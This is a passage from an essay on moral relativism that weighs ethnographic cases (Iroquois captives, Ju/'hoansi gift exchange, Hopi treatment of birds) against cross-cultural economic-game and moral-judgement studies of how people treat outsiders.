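A case from 1637 suggests that the Iroquois and their neighbours did not need to think of a captive as an animal in order to torture and kill him. Jesuits living among the Hurons, who were at war with the Iroquois but had similar customs, saw a Huron chief receive an Iroquois captive in place of a nephew who had died. The chief spoke to him gently and called him nephew, but decided that his hands were too badly injured for him to live. The villagers burned him to death over the course of a night. They kept speaking kindly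 to him as they did it, though some of the kindness was mockery.

The practice gives constructivists one of their best examples. A family's decision made one prisoner a son and gave him a son's claims to food, protection and eventually a wife. Nothing about him before the decision gave him those claims. But the family could have had him killed instead, and a realist will say that he had a claim not to be tortured whatever they chose. It is harder to believe that the family's decision created that claim.

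The evidence comes mostly from missionaries. The Iroquois captured and tortured several of them, so they had reason to dwell on cruelty. They also had an interest in the adopted captives, because many were Hurons they had baptised. Other scholars, including William Starna and Ralph Watkins, have argued that many of the captives were slaves whom writers have mistaken for adopted relatives. If so, Sumner's exceptions for adopted persons and for slaves were harder to tell apart than he supposed, and fewer enemies became full members of the society than the Jesuits' figures suggest.

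### Gifts and names

The Ju/'hoansi kept up ties with distant people through a system of gifts called *hxaro*, which Wiessner studied in the 1970s. One partner gave the other something useful or attractive, such as beads, arrows or a blanket, and the other gave something comparable in return, often months or years later. A quick return would have looked like trade. Because of the delay, one partner nearly always owed the other, and as long as the gifts continued, both knew the relationship was sound.

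This mattered because a partner could visit in hard times and share the host's land and food. A typical adult had a dozen or more partners, some over a hundred kilometres away. When the nut harvest failed at one settlement in 1974, about half the people there went to stay with partners elsewhere. Without these ties, they would have had to stay with little to eat or move onto land where they had no recognised claim.

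Hxaro is therefore evidence against the idea that small groups fight everyone beyond the camp. But it is limited evidence of how the Ju/'hoansi treated outsiders, since most partners were relatives, however distant, and spoke the same language. The Ju/'hoansi used hxaro mainly to keep up ties with kin who lived far away.

They could also accept a stranger as a relative through shared names. Lorna Marshall, who lived among them in the 1950s, told of a man named Gao who went on an errand to a place he had never visited. The people there called him by a term that means roughly "strange or bad person." Gao quickly said he had heard that one man there had the same name as his father and that another had a brother called Gao. Names ran in families, so this made him a kind of relative, and they took him to their fire and fed him.

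Nothing about Gao changed when he mentioned the names, and nobody had checked his story. His reception could support two opposite conclusions. The Ju/'hoansi may have had no duties to strangers, so that he had to stop being one, or they may have been glad that the rules about names gave them an excuse to be decent to a frightened man. A single anecdote can't settle which is right, or show what would have happened if his father had had an unusual name.

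### Friends in other groups

Some people look for partners who are complete outsiders. To find out why, Anne Pisor and Michael Gurven worked in lowland Bolivia with the Tsimane', the Mosetén and a mixed population of migrants, many of them from the highlands. In *Risk buffering and resource access shape valuation of out-group strangers* (2016), they argued that a friend in another group can provide things that neighbours can't. If a flood destroys everybody's crops along one river, everybody there needs help at once, but a friend who lives elsewhere or does different work may still have food or cash to spare. They tested their account partly with an economic game in which people could give money to strangers from other groups.

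This gives people a selfish reason to be generous to outsiders, and that reason may not last. Cashdan cites Pierre van den Berghe's warning that people may insist more firmly on getting something back from members of other groups. A Tsimane' farmer may feed a hungry cousin for years but expect a trader to repay a favour by the next harvest. The relationship with the trader would still be moral in a sense, since returning favours is a widely shared value, but it differs from the duty to help someone who can never repay.

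Later work by Pisor suggests that apparent bias against outsiders may have another explanation. Ross and Pisor (2025), in *Perceived inequality and variability in the expression of parochial altruism*, studied two rural communities in Colombia where Afrocolombians live alongside the indigenous Emberá. They tried to include nearly every resident, and recorded who was friends with whom and who shared food or money. They combined these records with economic games and with interviews and observations from several months of living there.

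How much people favoured their own group varied considerably, both between the two communities and within each. Where favouritism occurred, it seemed to depend more on which group people thought was poorer than on group identity itself. Someone might give mostly to her own group because she believes, rightly or wrongly, that its members have lower incomes and need it more. The same rule could lead her to give to outsiders if they were poorer.

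Profitable dealings with outsiders can have lasting effects. Ross and Pisor cite a study by Saumitra Jha of medieval trading ports where Hindus and Muslims each gained from the other's business. Between 1850 and 1950, these towns were five times less prone to Hindu–Muslim riots than other places, although their populations were more mixed. Jha argues that trade had given people lasting institutions for getting along. The towns may have differed in other ways, but the finding is hard to reconcile with the view that mixing peoples is enough to make them fight.

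### Neighbours who do not make war on each other

Douglas Fry and other researchers have looked for what they call peace systems, clusters of neighbouring societies that do not make war on one another. In *Societies within peace systems avoid war and build positive intergroup relationships* (2021), Fry and colleagues compared 16 peace systems with 30 other societies. The peace systems tended to have a stronger shared identity, more ties between groups, and values and rituals that discouraged war.

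One example is the upper Xingu in Brazil, where about ten peoples speak languages from several unrelated families. They marry one another, attend one another's ceremonies and trade their specialities. One people makes the pots and another makes the best bows. Each people could make its own pots, but they prefer to depend on their neighbours.

The comparison can't show whether peace came before or after marriage and trade between villages. These ties may prevent war, but peace also makes them much easier. Still, the peace systems show that people who see themselves as distinct and don't understand each other's languages can live side by side without war for generations.

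Even these societies treat some people as outsiders. The anthropologist Thomas Gregor reported that people in the upper Xingu contrasted themselves with the "wild Indians" outside the system, whom they considered violent and barely civilised. The founders of the Iroquois league, another of Fry's examples, largely succeeded in ending the killing among the five nations, but the same nations raided their neighbours for captives. Sumner's description fits the league well, except that its we-group was very large and made up of several former others-groups.

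### What ethnographers could see

Ethnographers are outsiders themselves, and most of what they know about the treatment of outsiders begins with how the people they studied treated them. But they were unusual outsiders, since many arrived with money, medicine or tobacco, and with the backing of a colonial government. A village that welcomed such a visitor might have been much less generous to a hungry stranger from the next valley.

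Fieldworkers' hosts could also have good reasons to be careful. Pitt-Rivers did his first fieldwork in Grazalema, a Spanish town that had been a centre of anarchism before and during the Civil War, while Franco's regime watched him. *A Perfect Host* (2017), the introduction to a collection of his essays, describes how he avoided partisan politics in his book about the town and for decades published nothing about parts of his research. He later said that one could read the whole book as an illustration of an essay on secrecy and lying. If townspeople hid things from him even though he stayed for years, a survey team visiting for an afternoon presumably learned less.

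Colonial rule changed how people behaved as well as what they would say about it. By the time most ethnographers arrived, governments had often stopped local wars, and an ethnographer might not have realised how recent the peace was. Cashdan found that the link between war and loyalty rose from 0.44 to 0.60 when she left out societies whose wars had been stopped in this way. Elsewhere, colonial governments made relations worse by setting groups against one another.

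People also do not always follow the rules they state. When a Bedouin elder explains that nobody may turn away a guest, he is stating a rule that he is probably proud of. His statement is good evidence that his people believe they have this duty, but poor evidence of how often they fulfil it. To find that out, someone would have to count how many travellers asked for shelter and how many received it. Boasts about cruelty call for the same caution, because men who say that they always kill strangers may want a visitor to fear them.

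These problems affect estimates of how well people treated outsiders more than the conclusion that they had rules for treating them well. A host might exaggerate his generosity to impress an anthropologist, but it is unlikely that so many unrelated peoples falsely claimed to have guest-right for that reason.

### Where societies draw the line

Every society described here distinguishes its own people from outsiders, but the boundary varies. It may enclose a village, the speakers of a language, a league of nations or everyone who shares a set of ceremonies. Societies also differ in what they allow their members to do to outsiders. The coast people may merely leave a door shut, while the Ilongot of the Philippines used to cut off outsiders' heads. An outsider may cross the boundary by knocking at a door, knowing the right name or taking a dead man's place. In some societies, people keep the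 boundary from forming by patiently exchanging beads.

The strong claim is therefore false as a general account of human societies, although particular societies have come close to it at times. The weaker claim, that people put their own group first, still holds. The findings also give descriptive relativists some support, because societies differ in whether they feed strangers or attack them, and a list of shared values hides this serious moral difference.

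The variation also fits, at least in part, the second step of the constructivist's argument, that values follow ways of life. Hospitality is useful where travel is dangerous, distant partners are useful where harvests fail, and captives were useful to the Iroquois, whom epidemics had nearly destroyed. But the fit is far from exact, since the Iroquois badly needed new members and still tortured many captives to death.

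A realist can point out that most of these customs give the outsider a new status before requiring that he be treated well. The captive was taken in as a son and Gao was fed as a namesake, and neither was owed good treatment simply for being human. Hospitality comes closer to a duty towards all human beings, since in principle any stranger can ask for it. The realist may take it as a sign that people often recognised, dimly and with many exceptions, that strangers matter. A constructivist will answer that people invented the role of guest, like that of adopted son, because they needed a way to deal with outsiders.

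## Do people apply the same moral rules to strangers when tested?

People don't always follow the moral rules they state, and experiments partly get around this problem. Researchers give people in different societies a small sum of money and record what they do with it, or tell them a story about a wrong and vary where it happened. A game played with a day's wages can't show how someone would treat a freezing traveller, but it lets researchers directly compare how people treat insiders and outsiders, which ethnographies seldom do.

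### The games

In the dictator game, one player receives some money and decides how much to give to a second player, who has no say. In the ultimatum game, the second player can refuse the offer, and then neither gets anything. This makes generous offers harder to interpret, because a selfish player who expects a low offer to be refused has a good reason to offer half.

The random allocation game tests honesty more than generosity. A player sits alone with 30 coins, a two-coloured die and two cups that belong to different people. For each coin, the player silently chooses a cup and then rolls the die. If one colour comes up, the coin should go into the chosen cup, and if the other comes up, it should go into the other cup. Nobody else knows which cup the player chose, so cheating is easy and impossible to prove. A player who follows the rule will usually put 15 coins in each cup, give or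 take three. One player who puts 19 coins in her own cup may have been lucky, but if a whole village averages 19, some people have cheated.

Someone who gives a stranger nothing in the dictator game may be mean, but few moral codes require people to share a windfall with strangers, and most let them favour their friends. However, a person who obeys a die roll when it benefits a neighbour but cheats when it benefits a foreigner is applying a rule unequally.

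Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues (2025), in *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict*, use a formula that helps to separate different kinds of partiality:

*u* = *x* + α*x*ᵢ + γ*x*ₒ

Here *u* is how much a person values an outcome, *x* is the money she gets herself, *x*ᵢ is what a member of her group gets and *x*ₒ is what an outsider gets. The weights α and γ show how much she cares about each of them compared with herself. She is parochial if γ is smaller than α. If morality stopped at the edge of the group, as Sumner thought it did in early societies, γ would be zero, or negative where people want to hurt outsiders. With α at 0.6 and γ at 0.4, she puts her own group first but still counts an outsider's gain for two-thirds as much as an insider's. (The formula is a simplification. Taken literally, it predicts that hardly anybody splits the money in a dictator game,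 since anyone who cares less about the other player than about herself should keep it all.)

### Markets and anonymous partners

In *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment*, Henrich and colleagues (2010) ran three economic games with a total of 2,148 players in 15 populations, from Hadza foragers in Tanzania to wage workers in Missouri. The stake was a day's local wage, and the players did not know who their partners were. Two of the games were the dictator and ultimatum games. In the third, an onlooker received half the stake's value and could spend a fifth of that money to punish a stingy first player, who then lost three times what the onlooker had spent.

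The researchers calculated the share of each household's calories that came from the market rather than from its own hunting, fishing or farming. The average share ranged from zero among the Hadza to 100% in Missouri and in Accra, Ghana. People in communities that bought more of their food made higher offers, even after the analysis accounted for age, sex, education, income, wealth, household size and community size. An increase of 20 percentage points in the share of food bought was associated with offers about 2 to 3.4 percentage points higher. Christians and Muslims also offered more than followers of local religions in two of the games.

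| Game | Average offers in different populations | Predicted rise from no market and a local religion to full market and a world religion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dictator | 26% to 47% of the stake | 23 points |
| Ultimatum | 25% to 51% | 20 points |
| Third-party punishment | 20% to 43% | 11 points |

These results fit well with Curry and colleagues' prediction that societies would give most weight to the kinds of cooperation they most depend on. They also support the second step of the constructivist's argument, that values follow ways of life. But people who already deal fairly with strangers may find it easier to trade, so fairness could lead to trade rather than result from it. The Au and the Sursurunga, both of Papua New Guinea, made fairly high offers, although the Au bought only about 1% of their food. Market involvement and the other factors together explained only about a tenth of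 the differences between individual offers.

The evidence on religion is weaker. On average, 89% of the participants were Christians or Muslims, which left few people to compare them with. The link also disappeared when the researchers controlled for differences between continents. Henrich and colleagues call any conclusion about it "quite tentative".

They also found that people in larger communities were more willing to pay to punish low offers. They argue that people in small communities can rely on reputation instead. That would fit the Ju/'hoansi, who readily criticised people they knew. An anonymous game rules out that kind of control, so it may make people in small communities look more tolerant of unfairness than they are.

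However, an anonymous partner isn't necessarily an outsider, since a player who knows nothing about the other person may imagine a neighbour or a foreigner. The study therefore shows how people treat someone they have no known relationship with, but not whether they treat outsiders worse than insiders.

### Gods who watch

Lang, Purzycki and colleagues (2019), in *Moralizing gods, impartiality, and religious parochialism across 15 societies*, told players which group the recipients belonged to. Their 2,228 participants, who included Hadza foragers, Turkana herders in Kenya and Hindus in Mauritius, played the random allocation game, the dictator game or both. In each round, players divided coins between two cups. A cup might belong to the player, a local person of the same religion, someone of the same religion in a distant village, or a distant member of another religion. The researchers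 chose religious outsiders whose groups were not in direct conflict with the players' own.

On average, players favoured themselves and local people over people far away. The random allocation game gave them more privacy to cheat than the dictator game, but they were more even-handed in it. They seem to have been more willing to withhold a gift from someone far away than to break a rule at that person's expense.

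The researchers also asked whether an important local god watches people and punishes them, and turned the answers into a score from 0 to 1. In the random allocation game, people with the highest score had 26% higher odds than people with the lowest of putting a coin in a distant fellow believer's cup instead of their own (95% confidence interval 6% to 49%). This would raise an allocation of 13 of the 30 coins to nearly 15. In the dictator game, the difference was up to 1.25 coins out of ten.

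A fellow believer in a distant village is a stranger who shares the same religion. When the other cup belonged to a member of a different religion, the same belief made no reliable difference to how honestly people followed the die. The estimate was compatible with anything from 21% lower to 49% higher odds of giving the outsider a coin. People who believed more strongly in a punishing god tended to give outsiders more at Christian sites and less at other sites, but Lang and colleagues warn that their sample was too small to be confident of this. Belief in watchful gods seems to widen the group that people treat fairly, but it is not clear that the wider group includes people of other religions.

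It is also uncertain whether the belief causes the fairness. Players who were reminded of the god, by a religious image or object or by playing in a temple, gave distant fellow believers about as much as players who had no reminder. *Gods are watching and so what* (Bendixen, Lightner and colleagues, 2023), which uses data from the same project, reports that people who named more moral offences when asked what angers their god were not reliably fairer to distant fellow believers. If religion does make people more impartial, the thought of being watched may matter more than what the god is supposed to disapprove of.

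### Compatriots and invented teams

In *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world*, Romano, Sutter and colleagues (2021) had 18,411 people play a prisoner's dilemma online. Each player started with ten units of money and could send any number of them to a partner, who would receive double. The partner had the same choice. The two players earn the most together if both send everything, but each earns more by keeping everything, whatever the other does. Everyone played 12 times, with four compatriots, four foreigners and four people of unknown nationality.

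Players sent more to compatriots in all 42 countries, and the difference was statistically significant in 39 of them. The average difference was small, at just over a fifth of a standard deviation. Players sent about 41% of their money overall, so they were clearly willing to give some to foreigners too. Most of the money was hypothetical, but favouritism hardly changed when the researchers used real money with some players in Brazil, India and Poland. The samples were a more serious limitation. The researchers aimed to represent each country by age, gender and income, but fewer than a quarter of participants in Pakistan were women.

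For half of the decisions, players knew their choices would appear online under a pseudonym. This made them more generous to everyone but no more partial to compatriots, so the favouritism does not seem to have been meant to impress observers. Players also expected compatriots to send more, which may partly explain why they sent compatriots more.

Some theories predict that favouritism will be weaker where courts and governments work well, because people there can deal with outsiders at less risk. Romano and colleagues found no sign of this. Favouritism was also unrelated to how religious a country was, and it varied about ten times as much between people in the same country as between countries.

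This can be consistent with the results on markets because the two studies measured different things. Henrich and colleagues measured how much people give to someone they know nothing about, while Romano and colleagues measured the gap between what people give compatriots and what they give others. In the online study, the total amount players sent varied by country and was higher, for example, where people can easily form new relationships. A society could become more generous to everybody without narrowing the gap.

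Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup (2025), in *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries*, sorted 1,850 people into teams using a colour-identification task and had them compete for a bonus. The teams had existed for only a few minutes when each person made a series of choices between keeping the most for themselves and giving up a little so that another player got considerably more. The odds of a generous choice were about 4.6 times as high when the other player was on the same team, and favouritism appeared in every country.

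This effect is much stronger than the one Romano and colleagues found for nationality, probably because the teams had just been competing and the players knew nothing else about each other. The result suggests that people readily favour almost any group they find themselves in. A constructivist can accept that this readiness is part of human nature and add that societies decide which groups matter.

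Favouritism varied considerably between countries and was smaller where governments were more effective, as Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup had predicted. They had also expected it to be smaller in more religious and more individualistic countries, but found the opposite. With only 20 countries and several national characteristics in the same analysis, none of these links is very secure. The researchers also used webcams to track where people looked. On average, people took longer and looked at more of the information when the choice affected a teammate, although in some countries they did so for opponents.

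### People who favour outsiders

People can favour compatriots when giving but treat them more harshly when competing. Romano, Gross and De Dreu (2024), in *The nasty neighbor effect in humans*, had people in 51 countries play a contest in which an attacker spends money to try to take a defender's money, and the defender spends money to protect it. Players spent more on both attack and defence when the opponent was a compatriot. In a later study in Britain, participants trusted compatriots more than foreigners with their money but also spent more on attacking them. The researchers link this nastiness to a feeling that resources within the group are scarce.

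The researchers also reanalysed the prisoner's dilemma data from 42 countries and found that 48% of players had sent more to compatriots, 32% had sent more to foreigners and people of unknown nationality, and 20% had sent both groups the same amount.

These figures are a reminder that an average can hide people who do the opposite, but they probably exaggerate how many people prefer outsiders. Players were sorted by comparing their average over four decisions about compatriots with their average over eight about everyone else. A player who doesn't care about nationality but varies the amounts out of boredom will rarely have two exactly equal averages, and she is about as likely to be counted as favoring foreigners as favoring compatriots. If chance put equal numbers of such players in each group, it could account for all of the 32% who seemed to favor foreigners and two-thirds of the 48%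 who seemed to favor compatriots.

The 20% are also hard to interpret because they include anyone who sent nothing to anybody, and such a player looks impartial however much he dislikes foreigners. Böhm and colleagues avoid this problem by having people divide money between an insider and an outsider, with nothing at stake for themselves. In five studies with 1,121 people, about half of the measurements showed no preference for insiders, and most of the rest showed a mild one. Some participants supported Borussia Dortmund or Schalke 04, German football clubs that are bitter rivals. How parochial people were also depended on which outsiders the researchers asked about, so a person may not have a single γ for everyone outside the group.

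### Need and the scope of concern

Ross and Pisor studied two Colombian communities and found that the same people can behave very differently in different games. Each participant saw photographs of all the adults in the community. In a giving game, they could keep coins or put them on any of the photographs. In a taking game, each photograph already had a 500-peso coin on it, which the participant could take or leave. In a third game, they could pay 1,000 pesos to make someone else lose 4,000.

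In the giving game, Afrocolombians and Emberá favoured their own group in both communities, even after the analysis controlled for kinship and wealth. But few people paid to make others lose money, and those who did showed no clear ethnic preference. The communities differed most in the taking game. Inland, both groups took more from each other than from their own members. On the coast, Afrocolombians left coins for the Emberá at least as often as for other Afrocolombians.

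Ross and Pisor attribute this difference to perceived need, since both groups think it is right to take from people who can afford it. Afrocolombian households were on average about 3.7 times as wealthy as Emberá households in both places. Everyone on the coast recognised this, but many Afrocolombians inland thought their Emberá neighbours were as well off as the Emberá on a nearby reserve, and so saw no reason not to take from them.

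This is a plausible account of the taking game, but it doesn't explain why coastal Afrocolombians still favoured their own group when they gave money away. Also, the evidence about what inland Afrocolombians believed comes from informal conversations. To test the explanation properly, the researchers would need to ask each participant how poor each neighbour seemed, and they plan to do something like this.

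Surveys can cover many more people, though they record what people say they would do. In *Universalism*, Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden (2025) had 64,000 people in 60 countries divide hypothetical money to measure how their altruism depends on their relationship to the recipient. They use "universalism" to mean, roughly, giving strangers the same weight as people one is close to. This differs from a value being universally held, and a country could have many universalists even if no value were universally valid.

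They found that universalism differs widely within and between countries. *Universalism* reports that people in more universalist countries trust a wider range of people, and that universalism varies with economic, political and religious organisation. *Moral Universalism*, an earlier version of the paper, attributes almost all of the variation to people's moral views about how to treat different kinds of relationship. If so, some people who favour their friends think this is right, and are not just failing to live up to an impartial standard. The earlier version also gives tentative evidence that living in a democracy makes people more universalist.

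These experiments and surveys suggest that, on average, people almost everywhere favour insiders to some extent. The strength of this preference varies widely between individuals and depends on who the outsiders are and whether people are giving, taking or competing. Institutions probably affect how much people give to strangers. It is much less certain that they also reduce the preference for insiders, since the 42-nation experiment found no such effect on preference for compatriots.

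### Turiel's test

Someone who gives less to outsiders may still think that robbing them is as wrong as robbing members of their own group. To find out, researchers have to study people's moral judgements as well as their conduct.

Elliot Turiel distinguished moral rules from conventions, and an interviewer can test which kind a child takes a rule to be. If a child says it is wrong to wear pyjamas to school, the interviewer asks whether it would still be wrong if the head teacher allowed it, or in a country where all the children did it. A child who says no regards the rule as a convention. Turiel's theory predicts that children will say hitting another child would still be wrong, because people think that rules about harm, rights and justice hold everywhere and at all times, and that no authority can cancel them.

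The test shows what sort of rule a person takes something to be, and not whether the rule is valid.

### Seven wrongs in seven societies

In *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, Fessler, Barrett and colleagues (2015) gave a version of this test to 237 adults. Five of the societies were small-scale: the Tsimane' of Bolivia, the Shuar of Ecuador, the Karo Batak of Indonesia, the Sursurunga, and the people of Yasawa in Fiji. The other participants came from a village in western Ukraine and two cities in California.

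Everyone heard about seven wrongs. In each, a man did one of the following: stole a stranger's money, cheated a stranger in a market, beat his wife without provocation, injured a friend who had hurt him by accident, spread a false rumour about a rival, bribed a witness so that an innocent man suffered for a fight, or raped a woman he didn't know. Participants rated each act on a five-point scale from "extremely bad" to "extremely good". They then rated it again supposing that a local authority had said it was not bad, that it had happened long ago, and that it had happened far away in another society.

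In the first ratings, an average of 95% of participants called each act bad or extremely bad, and nobody found more than one of the seven acceptable. Three of the acts had strangers as victims, so every participant must have condemned at least two of those three. This is strong evidence against the view that morality in small-scale societies protects only people one knows. It doesn't fully settle the matter, because participants may have imagined a stranger from their own people.

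In all seven societies, people judged the acts less harshly when they had happened long ago or far away. An authority's approval had the same effect in four societies, and in the other three the effect was in the same direction but not statistically significant. The Ukrainian villagers changed their ratings a lot, the Californians less, and the Yasawans only a little. Which ratings changed most also varied by society. Cheating a stranger in the market was one of the wrongs whose ratings changed least among the Shuar and the Ukrainians, but one of those that changed most in California, in Yasawa and among the Tsimane'.

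Fessler and colleagues explain this by what people gain from condemning others. Criticising a thief can make enemies, but it also warns other thieves off and shows the neighbours that the critic can be trusted. A thief in another country poses no threat, and few neighbours care what anyone thinks of him. Natural selection should therefore have given people stronger feelings about wrongs committed nearby. The results fit this account, but participants may also have softened their judgements because they thought, for example, that people long ago knew no better, or that a respected leader who excused the act had learned of a good reason to.

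### The dispute over the ratings

Jared Piazza and Paulo Sousa argued in 2016 that these data support Turiel's side. They pointed out that only a minority of participants softened their rating at all, and only a minority changed an act from wrong to not wrong. They also thought the researchers should have asked simply whether each act was wrong, instead of using a graded scale.

In *Moral parochialism misunderstood* (2016), Fessler, Holbrook and colleagues replied that they had predicted only that people would condemn distant wrongs less, not that they would find them acceptable. When they reduced the ratings to two categories, condemned or not condemned, they still found the effect overall and in six of the seven societies. On average, more than four times as many people softened their ratings as hardened them when an authority approved of the act, more than nine times as many when the act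 was long ago, and more than 11 times as many when it was far away.

These ratios are weaker evidence than they seem. The scale had only two grades of condemnation, and the main analysis included only acts that the participant had condemned at first. Anyone who began at "extremely bad" could move in only one direction, so even random wavering would have produced more softening than hardening. The questions also came in a fixed order of authority, the past and then distance, and the ratios rise in that order. Someone who hears the same question a fourth time may start to think the interviewer wants a different answer.

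A later study removed some of these problems. Holbrook, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Moral parochialism and causal appraisal of transgressive harm*, stopped 52 people on the streets of Seoul and 69 in Los Angeles and asked them about six of the seven wrongs, leaving out the rape. They used a nine-point scale, on which 1 meant extremely bad and 5 neither good nor bad. They varied the order of the three follow-up questions but always presented the original version first.

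| Setting | Average rating in Los Angeles | Average rating in Seoul |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original version | 1.98 | 2.01 |
| Approved by local leaders | 2.43 | 2.38 |
| Far away | 2.23 | 2.61 |
| Long ago | 2.31 | 2.64 |

All six changes from the original version were statistically significant. In Los Angeles, the leaders' approval now made the most difference, so the order of the questions can't explain the whole pattern. Some individual wrongs were exceptions, such as wife-beating, which people in Los Angeles judged no more leniently when leaders approved of it. Holbrook and colleagues take such exceptions as evidence that people were not just changing their answers to please the interviewer. That seems reasonable, although people who usually follow an interviewer's hints may simply resist them on wife-beating.

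### Less bad and permissible

Most people's answers support Turiel's theory if it means only that people think an injustice is wrong wherever and whenever it happens. Even the most lenient average in Seoul, 2.64, is much closer to "extremely bad" than to the neutral point. But the evidence is against a stronger version of the theory, in which people condemn an injustice equally strongly regardless of place and time.

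People often think one act is less bad than another without thinking it is allowed, as with stealing a bicycle and stealing someone's savings. They also distinguish how wrong an act is from how much to blame the person who did it. Someone may think that a slave owner in ancient Rome deserves less blame than one today, but that slavery was just as wrong then. The question "How good or bad is what he did?" doesn't separate these judgments. A person could give a milder rating because she thinks the act was less bad but still wrong, because she blames the slave owner less, or only because she feels less strongly about people who died two thousand years ago.

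Someone who thought theft was permissible in another society would not object to a thief there, and would have to say that the victim had no grounds for complaint. A few participants may have held this view, since some ratings moved out of the range of condemnation. But more participants moved only from "extremely bad" to "bad", and they still applied the rule against theft to the distant thief.

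The answers about authority are the most awkward for a cultural constructivist. If a community's approval decides what is wrong, and local leaders speak for their community, then a leader's statement that wife-beating is not bad should count heavily in its favour. Yet most participants still condemned acts that such leaders had approved. The constructivist can reply that leaders don't make an act right just by saying so, and that the participants were still relying on the moral practice they had grown up with.

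## Do societies disagree about values or only about facts and circumstances?

Suppose the coast family who sent the traveller away thought that the inns still had beds. The next morning they learn that the inns were full and are ashamed. They agreed with the hill people all along that nobody should leave a stranger to freeze, and were wrong only about where she could sleep. If every moral difference between societies were like this, different customs would be no evidence of different basic values, and the first step of the constructivist's argument would fail. There would also be more hope of settling moral conflicts. As Edwards points out, people might be able to resolve a conflict that arises from different factual beliefs, but perhaps not one that remains after they have allowed for those beliefs.

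A basic disagreement is one that would remain if both sides knew the same facts and judged the same act in the same circumstances. Since no two societies agree on all the facts, researchers can only look for factual differences that might explain a moral disagreement and check whether they do.

### Killing the old

The psychologist Karl Duncker argued in a 1939 article, *Ethical Relativity?*, that much moral variety is superficial. He thought people judge an act by its "situational meaning", or what they take it to be in its setting. So two peoples may judge the same outward behaviour differently because they see it as different acts. Solomon Asch, another psychologist, developed the argument in the 1950s, and the philosopher James Rachels later made a version of it familiar to students.

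The killing or abandonment of the old is a standard example. Imagine a band of hunters who move camp every few weeks in winter. An old man is finding it hard to keep up, and his son kills him with his consent. A visitor from a town might conclude that these people place little value on their parents' lives. But there may be two things the visitor doesn't know:

1. The band has too little food to stay where it is and no means of carrying him. If it waits for him, the children may starve.
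2. The band believes that people live on in the next world in the bodies they had when they died. A father who dies while he can still walk will walk for ever, and one who lingers will be helpless for ever.

Westermarck had already noted the first kind of explanation. The second, a difference in belief, is more surprising because it could make killing a healthy parent a kindness even when food is plentiful. A townsman who shared the belief might wonder whether he should kill his own father. People who kill their parents and people who don't may therefore both hold that children should look after their parents.

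This account can be tested in principle. If the band settles down with plenty of stored food and stops believing that the dead keep their bodies, sons should stop killing their fathers and may look back on the custom with horror. If the sons keep killing them because they find old people a nuisance, the visitor was right about their values.

Scarcity explains why the band must leave somebody behind, but not why it should be the old. Another band with just as little food might abandon newborn babies, or share the food equally and hope everyone survives. If the two bands had the same beliefs and prospects, they would disagree about whose life comes first. The belief about the next world may not be the real cause of the killing either. It could have spread because it comforted sons who had to kill their parents anyway, in which case the killing would continue without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia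 of Philosophy rightly says that anyone who explains a disagreement away must show that their explanation is the best one, not just a possible one.

### Brandt and the Hopi

The American philosopher Richard Brandt tried to find a case where such explanations fail. According to Doris and Stich's *As a Matter of Fact* (2005), existing ethnographies recorded plenty of moral differences but often gave little idea of how far these came from differences in religion or other non-moral beliefs. Brandt therefore did his own fieldwork among the Hopi of the American Southwest and published *Hopi Ethics* in 1954.

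The answer mattered to Brandt's own moral theory. In that theory, a moral judgement is justified for a person if it fits the attitudes they would have if they were impartial, fully informed and vividly aware of the relevant facts, and free from abnormal states of mind such as insanity, exhaustion or depression. If everyone would have the same attitude under these conditions, the matching judgement is justified for everyone. If attitudes would still differ, the theory leads to relativism.

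Hopi children sometimes caught birds and kept them as "pets". They tied a bird to a string and took it out to play, so roughly that it seldom lived long. One informant told Brandt, "Sometimes they get tired and die. Nobody objects to this." Brandt expected many white Americans to object, and looked for a factual belief that would account for the difference. His informants did not think that birds are insensitive to pain, or that an animal which suffered would be rewarded in an afterlife. Brandt found that the Hopi regarded animals as closer to human beings than the average white American did. He concluded that there was a "basic difference of attitude", although he warned that ethnography is too uncertain for anyone to be very confident of this.

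Brandt's evidence is better than most because he looked for facts that would have undermined his conclusion. But he could only check the beliefs he thought of. His own theory also requires vivid awareness, which is more than correct belief. Children and their parents can know that a bird feels pain without ever picturing what it is like to be that bird. If the Hopi had pictured it and still not minded, the case for a disagreement about values would be stronger. "Nobody objects" also describes tolerance, and plenty of white Americans presumably tolerated boys who shot at birds for fun.

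On Brandt's account, the Hopi tolerated cruelty to animals even though they did not think of animals as very unlike themselves. The case shows that people can feel close to a creature without thinking they have duties to it.

### Moody-Adams's objection

The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams criticised Brandt's study in 1997, using Duncker's idea of situational meaning. If acts, words and institutions get their meaning from a particular culture, a visitor can't be sure that the Hopi and their critics are judging the same thing. What Brandt called rough play might be something else to a Hopi parent. Moody-Adams thought this problem might be "insuperable" for anyone who claims to have found a moral disagreement between cultures that no argument could settle. She also objected that fieldworkers often rely on a few informants and mistakenly treat their views as the belief of a whole people.

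*Moral Psychology*, John Doris and Stephen Stich's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, replies that careful observation and interviews can tell us a good deal about what people mean. It adds that if they can't, fieldwork can't show that societies basically agree either. Doris and Alexandra Plakias argued along the same lines in 2008.

The first reply is better. Brandt asked his informants about pain and the afterlife to find out how they saw the birds' treatment. A critic who thinks he misunderstood the practice should suggest what it meant to the Hopi and why that would make it acceptable. The second reply is correct, but a stalemate is worse for the constructivist, who needs moral variety as a premise, than for a realist who only wants to block the argument.

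Learning what a practice means can also make a disagreement look deeper. LibreTexts' *Morality Here and There* describes a Sherpa trial in which the villagers flogged a man accused of murder and then flogged his accuser. They settled the matter by throwing dice. The accused won two throws out of three, and the accuser had to give him a token gift. An outsider may suppose that the Sherpa think flogging and dice reveal the truth. But according to this account, the Sherpa were not mainly interested in the truth, and everyone went away more or less satisfied. If they cared more about ending the quarrel than about finding the murderer, correcting their views on dice would not change their idea of a good trial. (Velleman draws a more radical conclusion from cases like this, that communities may not even be asking the same question.)

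### Insults in the American South

Doris, Stich and Plakias thought they could find stronger evidence among people who share a country and a language. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen had argued in 1996 that many white southerners in the United States belong to a culture of honour, in which a man who lets an insult pass looks weak enough to bully. They traced this to settlers from remote herding regions of Britain. A herd, unlike a field, can be stolen overnight, so a herder with no sheriff to help him needs a reputation for hitting back.

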